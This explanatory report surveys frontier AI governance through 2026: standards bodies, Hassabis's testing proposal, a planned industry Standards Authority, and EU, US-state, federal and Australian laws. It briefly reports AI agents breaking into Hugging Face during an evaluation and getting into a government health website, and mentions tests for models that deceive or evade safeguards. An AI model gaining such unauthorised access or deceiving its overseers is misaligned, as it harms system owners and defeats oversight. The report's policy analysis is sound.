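An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to assess the risks of its AI systems, make named people responsible for them and correct problems it finds. A certification firm checks this by reading records and interviewing staff. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities.

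The developer chooses the certification firm, pays it and gives it access. However, an accreditation body supervises the firm and can withdraw its approval, a safeguard that the White House accord lacks. A developer that fails an audit can lose its certificate and any customers that require one.

Such customers are also the main reason standards persist. Once large buyers write a standard into their contracts, suppliers reorganise their work around it and audit firms train staff to check it. Buyers, suppliers and audit firms would then all have to switch to a better standard at about the same time. ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, dates from 1987 and is still in use after several revisions.

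Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that a company could follow to help defend itself in court. If a law cites a particular edition of a standard, that edition keeps its legal role even after it has been replaced. If the law cites whichever edition is newest, it can adapt, but the private committee that writes the standard can then change what the law requires in practice without a vote in the legislature.

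### The European committee's delays

The European Union's AI Act relies on citing privately written standards. JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, by April 30, 2025.

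JTC 21 missed that date, and during 2025 the expected finish moved into 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced emergency measures that allowed small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it won the vote after public consultation. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025.

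Even if the target is met, a standard will carry a presumption of compliance, and so have its full legal effect, only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support, partly because the standards were not ready.

JTC 21's members write rules and leave inspections to others, so they don't need access to any company's models. The committee cannot penalise anyone, but the Commission can refuse to cite its work and regulators can enforce the Act. National standards bodies nominate the experts, and employers, many of them companies, pay for most of the experts' time. The committee's independence therefore depends mainly on who can afford to send experts to years of meetings.

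The current draft standards would do little to control frontier models, because the EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 after less than a year of drafting.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) make a similar distinction in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, after interviewing 50 standards experts. The experts praised the formal bodies for their reputation, sound procedures and broad international membership, but doubted that these bodies could keep up with the technology or settle disputes about values. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal bodies should standardise well-established practices and leave the newest technical problems to specialised partners that work with regulators.

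In June 2026, INCITS, an American standards committee, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a standard for managing frontier AI risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's support for Appia, a body meant to turn broad international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. Appia's work could fix a weakness of standards like ISO/IEC 42001, whose wording is so general that two auditors can expect quite different things.

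### Hassabis's proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would be much faster than ISO. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as his model. His plan would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
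2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities, for example in biology and cybersecurity, and looks for signs that the model deceives people or avoids its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

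Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months, which would allow twelve revisions in the time ISO usually needs for one standard. He also wants the body to write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Under Hassabis's proposal, industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI, but he does not say who would appoint them. Developers would control access at first, and there would be no formal penalty until the tests became compulsory.

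The plan also ties its checks to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation, so a check shortly before release could have come too late. Nguyen and colleagues would close this gap by giving evaluators access to models that companies use only internally. They would also put access and several years of funding in one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

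Many executives liked the proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

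Bengio's worry is reasonable, because step 4 has no date and the proposal does not say who would decide that the tests have proved reliable. Developers that dislike the results could delay step 4 by asking for better tests.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

Hassabis hoped the body would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the same summary, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

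OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

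Its planned tasks, as 李 relays them, are to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certify independent auditors.

The last two could fix weaknesses in the joint pledges. A shared interpretation of the 2023 commitments would make it harder for a company to choose the easiest one, and certified auditors would give the White House accord the common auditing standard it lacks. But the accord's signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, so if the authority opens in 2027, the companies will already have chosen the auditors it certifies.

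Several basic questions were still open in September. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the government's institute, then called CAISI. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for the growing amount of testing. Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The authority's enforcement powers also remained undefined, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

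The choice of leaders shows how hard it is to be independent in a small field. The working group discussed former officials from both parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a Republican secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. METR has the expertise, but in October it agreed to assess Anthropic, one of the companies planning the authority. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

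The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still calling on companies to agree on industry-wide standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he wants developers to stop at common limits until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

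Such a limit would be more precise than most promises developers have made to one another. An examiner would still need access to unfinished models. They would also need a common set of test texts, because perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces. Pachocki did not propose a starting value or a date.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practices, supports research and lets members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Its members fund and control it, and it does not license models or punish developers.

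The Standards Authority would go further than the Forum by setting rules and certifying the people who check compliance. But it could begin with fewer companies, since Meta, a Forum member, may be outside its first assessments. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new body would solve much and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions mainly to answer public concern. The Forum has formally survived for more than three years, partly because it requires so little of its members.

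### What stands behind FINRA and INPO

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers and licenses the people who sell securities. Member fees fund it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is a 1938 statute.

Federal law gives FINRA most of its power. Almost every firm that trades securities with the American public must be a member, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Members must also hand over records when FINRA investigates them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

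The law may even require government supervision of such powers. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the firm would probably win its argument that a private body cannot have the final say over who may work in an industry. The Standards Authority could still expel a company that had joined by contract, but the company could keep releasing models.

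Even FINRA's strong powers help only if it uses them. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also reports a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year, FINRA labeled no firms, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG works for firms that bring securities lawsuits, which gives it a reason to look for failures, but it based its count on public records.

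The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has less formal power. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of other companies learn them. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company pays more for insurance if its plant gets a bad grade.

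INPO still needed a regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, argues that the industry listened to INPO partly because the Commission could step in if INPO failed.

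| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who grants access | Who imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | Board with more public than industry members | Members must provide records | FINRA, with review by the SEC |
| INPO | Electricity companies | Mostly industry executives | Members must accept visits | Other members and the insurer; the federal regulator can close a plant |
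| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Members choose what to share | Nobody |
| Hassabis's proposal | Mostly industry | Not specified | Developers at first, later the law | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails stays off the market |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Not announced | A working group from the companies is choosing candidates | Undecided | Undecided |

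Industry pays for both FINRA and INPO, so industry money alone does not make a body useless. Unlike the Standards Authority plan, both have assured access and a government agency that can act when the private body doesn't. The plan also lacks an equivalent of INPO's insurer, but it would share INPO's main advantage of drawing on insiders who know the technology.

INPO's members had another reason to cooperate that AI developers lack, because most served separate regions and did not compete for customers, while another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. An AI developer may also suffer from a rival's accident, but it could win the rival's customers.

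*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that a public authority should set mandatory standards. In ARI's view, a body like the Standards Authority could advise on the rules but should not have the final word, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. ARI points out that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year.

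### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Other designs put a government behind private overseers from the start. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, published one in April 2025:

1. A legislature lets a public commission license private oversight bodies that are independent of industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them. The body writes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
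3. While the developer is certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models cannot sue it for damages. The protection does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct or gross negligence by the developer.
4. The oversight body can withdraw certification from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission reviews the oversight bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

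Developers would have a reason to join without a law forcing them, and competing bodies could try out different methods. But victims would lose the right to sue certified developers for many kinds of harm. If courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, protection from lawsuits would give them little reason to join, and the least careful could stay out.

Thomas's supervised self-regulatory organisation would require the leading developers to join, so they could not leave. This makes it much closer to FINRA than the Standards Authority is. But it would need an act of Congress, and there would be no alternative organisation if its methods turned out to be poor.

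SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each organization would submit a plan for controlling risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, certify models that met its requirements and report to the legislature every year. A developer sued for injury or property damage could use the certificate as a defence.

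A related bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405, dealt with the auditors. In its 2025 form, auditors would register with a state agency, and anyone could report their misconduct through the agency's website. The bill also restricted business ties and job moves between auditors and the companies they examined. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed both bills. The provisions described here come from the original texts and may differ from the final laws. Of these provisions, the legal defence in SB 813 matters most because it was the main reward for a developer that volunteered.

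### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

When developers can choose among several verifiers, a verifier can win customers by making its checks easy to pass. Ball's design and the original SB 813 both try to prevent this by threatening to revoke the verifier's licence. The threat's effectiveness depends on how likely the supervisor is to notice lenient checks.

Leniency pays for a verifier whenever the extra profit it brings each year, *g*, is greater than *qV*, where *V* is the value of the verifier's licence and *q* is the yearly chance that the supervisor discovers the leniency and revokes the licence. For example, if leniency brings an extra $3 million a year and the licence is worth $20 million, that chance has to exceed 15% a year to make strictness the better choice.

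A supervisor that acts only after a disaster will not reach the 15% chance of detection needed to make leniency unprofitable. If a lenient certificate has a 1% chance of leading to a visible disaster each year, the verifier's expected loss is only $200,000. If the supervisor has a 20% chance of re-examining the verifier's work each year and always recognises leniency, the expected loss is $4 million. But if it recognises leniency only half the time, the loss falls to $2 million and leniency is profitable again. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so a supervisor could easily mistake a weak test for a reasonable difference of method.

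Ball's design also gives developers a reason to avoid verifiers that look careless, because developers lose their legal protection if the verifier that certified them loses its licence. The original SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke approval when a verifier's methods became obsolete or it lost its independence from industry, even if no accident had occurred. AB 1405's limits on job moves would address the risk that auditors are lenient with a company because they hope to work there later.

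Thomas's single organisation removes competition between verifiers, but FINRA's unused label shows that an organisation without competitors can be lenient too. The government agency that approves the organisation's rules would also have to check how the organisation applies them.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work and its funding. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. Verifiers could not then win customers by lowering the standard, because they would not write it. The difficult part is finding the outside funding, since a government that provides it can also withdraw it.

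The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler safeguard, in which a supervisor collects fees from developers and assigns the verifiers itself. This would keep several verifiers in business without making them compete for customers. Ball's design and the original SB 813 instead let developers choose their verifiers.

The shortage of people who can test frontier models would be a problem for any of these arrangements. If only two or three verifiers are competent, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an examiner, so the supervisor will hesitate to do it. The supervisor would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

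## Laws that were enacted, postponed, rewritten or overridden

A statute, unlike a company pledge, can create the power to license verifiers, assign them to developers and fine them for carelessness. It should probably also last longest, because veto points make it hard to repeal.

A legal duty can disappear without being repealed. Legislators may give it up to get a bill signed, postpone it before it applies, or replace the law that contains it. Congress can also override a duty imposed by state law.

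### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line.

Most developers of such models must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer of such a model must:

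- notify the European Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

American laws on frontier AI set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. A common estimate of the computation used to train a text model is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of model weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. A model of that size would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

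The Act leaves much of the detail to the code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies to those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a risk framework, give the Commission a report on each model before release, and usually let outside evaluators test the model. It must also report incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

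By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show that its own methods meet them, so it can expect more requests for information. A developer that leaves the code is still bound by the Act, so it does not escape its obligations as it would by leaving a joint pledge.

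The EU nearly dropped these duties before the Act passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of such models follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The final Act kept binding duties and used a code to fill in the details.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, followed the veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, hire auditors every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency backed by outside checks, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written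 both bills, revised SB 53 along those lines.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
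- publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment;
- send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

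A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that lost control of a model without anyone being hurt might have nothing to report, unless the incident met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

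An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law also lacks SB 1047's rule against releasing dangerous models, so Wiener's original plan survives mainly as a duty for developers to make disclosures and follow their own frameworks. Developers that already had safety policies could accept this fairly easily, which may help the law last.

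### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

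New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the legislature passed the changes in early 2026. The changes reduced the maximum fines and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Much of the new text follows California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, which replaced a threshold based on spending on computation.

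The rewritten act is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act applies from January 1, 2027.

How durable the RAISE Act looks depends on the starting date. The rewritten text has kept all its duties so far, but the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 lost its strongest duty before anyone had to obey it.

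Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill still required annual audits when it was signed, whereas California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from theirs. Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier law requires outside audits.

### The high-risk duties that Europe postponed

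In 2026 the EU postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, not its duties for frontier models. High-risk systems include software for decisions about hiring, credit or school admission, and AI in products such as medical devices. Power alone does not make a frontier model high-risk, while a small company's program for sorting job applications can be high-risk even if it runs on a simple model.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under the original Act, these duties would have started on August 2, 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, with the European standards running late, the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

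The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It took effect six days before the first original deadline and delayed existing duties by 16 and 12 months, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2, 2026.

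A postponed duty is still in the law, but the delay can weaken it. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to. If companies now expect another delay, fewer will be ready in December 2027, which will be an argument for granting one.

### Colorado's replaced act

Colorado's 2024 AI act also dealt with decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess the systems' effects and, in many cases, let people appeal decisions.

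Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement law based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

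The lawsuits may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but the retreat had other causes. The governor had doubts when he signed the act, and the legislature postponed it months before President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The act also imposed new costs on many local employers and technology companies, whereas a frontier AI law directly affects only a few developers.

### Attempts to override state laws

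In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The original version of that year's large tax and spending bill would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung, 2026). The moratorium would have covered existing laws as well as new ones.

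The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, but not all 99 senators opposed the idea. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions, which Blackburn then abandoned. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, supporters including Cruz also voted to remove it.

Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The order cannot cancel state laws.

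In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's view of the law, so states could keep enforcing their own laws unless a court adopted that view.

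In Utah, political pressure stopped a bill before it became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which had the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

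### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Congress can override state laws directly. On June 4, 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

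The draft met resistance from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, which let each go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to July 23, although some accounts say June, when the draft came out.

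A copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dated July 22 divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
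| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Let a federally licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test would cover some companies that California's SB 53 does not classify as large. For example, a developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53.

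A new official in the Commerce Department could update the thresholds, but only by raising them. A higher threshold makes sense if ordinary companies start using 10²⁶ operations for harmless models. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

### The preemption clause

Section 9 of the bill covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. No state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas.

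States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, for example through privacy or civil rights law;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI;
- decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 already applied when Congress acted, so its obligations were not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at. Developers could cite the summary in court, although judges would give more weight to the clause's text.

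The clause also applies to more companies than the rest of the bill does. Section 9 defines a developer as any organisation that builds, trains or owns an AI model, however small. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophes. If a state required the makers of medical AI to report malfunctions that harmed patients, a small developer could argue that Congress had overridden this duty, even though its model was far below the 10²⁶ threshold and it owed no report under the federal law. ARI warned in July that the drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers in this way.

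ARI also objected to the timing. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so state duties would end as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, for example, California might be unable to enforce its framework duty from that day, but the federal duty would not apply until March 1, 2028. The gap could be longer for licensed verification, a market that ARI expects to take years to develop. The bill also lacks the June draft's three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it.

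Supporters of preemption argue that companies operating in all 50 states need consistent rules. Matt Schruers, the head of the technology trade group CCIA, said on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption was not an objective in itself. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his concern that different state requirements are hardest on smaller businesses. Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies to the June draft, and more strongly to a bill whose preemption has no end date.

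Trahan's office has another answer to the objection that preemption weakens enforcement. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue developers under the federal law. The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, argues that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". This is true of enforcement, but there would still be only one set of rules. If a later Congress weakened them, or a later official wrote weak regulations, state attorneys general could enforce only those weaker rules.

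The federal bill that would preempt California's SB 53 also copies much of it. Both require developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify important changes within 30 days, and they define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. The federal definition of a critical incident is broader, since it includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 could therefore lose its force while most of its obligations continued in federal law, much as the National Biological Service's work continued after the agency closed.

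### The November turn to a floor

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after the Democrats' midterm victories, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protected people less than it did. By November 29 she had not released the full text, so the July wording was still the only bill language available.

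*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Like the bill on the testing institute, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

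A floor would prevent a modest federal law from overriding a stricter state one, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. That could be awkward with California's SB 53 and the July text of the federal bill. The bill covers more kinds of incidents, but SB 53 covers some companies that the bill treats less strictly, such as a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI in three years. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find SB 53 weaker and strike it down, including its extra coverage. A court that compared them duty by duty would keep the stricter parts of each, and developers would have to follow the mixture of state and federal rules that the industry wanted to avoid.

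Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, prefers a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leaves courts to resolve direct conflicts. Under ordinary conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state rule if a company cannot obey both or if the state rule obstructs the federal law's purpose. Courts would not have to rank whole laws by how protective they are, though they would still have to decide what counts as an obstruction.

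The new Democratic majorities can shape a bill but cannot pass one over Trump's opposition. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and, with every member voting, 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. This makes a strong federal law hard to pass, but it also protects the state laws, because a bill to override those laws would need support from Democrats who have been moving away from that position.

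The FRONTIER Act will compete with other bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Another proposal, by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Some supporters of these bills may see the FRONTIER Act as too weak, which could make it harder to assemble a majority for any single bill.

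### Australia's plan

On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced that it would make safety and security rules binding on frontier developers operating in the country. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

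- keep security controls in place during development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. If Parliament agrees, Australia would go beyond California by requiring developers to allow independent evaluation.

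So far the Australian government has announced a policy but not a draft law. It has not chosen thresholds, penalties or a start date, and it describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. Developers can still influence all of this during consultation. At a similar stage, New York's bill had a release ban and California's had audits, but neither provision became law. The six duties in Australia's plan are therefore a useful record to compare with the final law.

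### What each law lost, and when

| Law | Enacted | Planned to apply | Applied | Duties lost |
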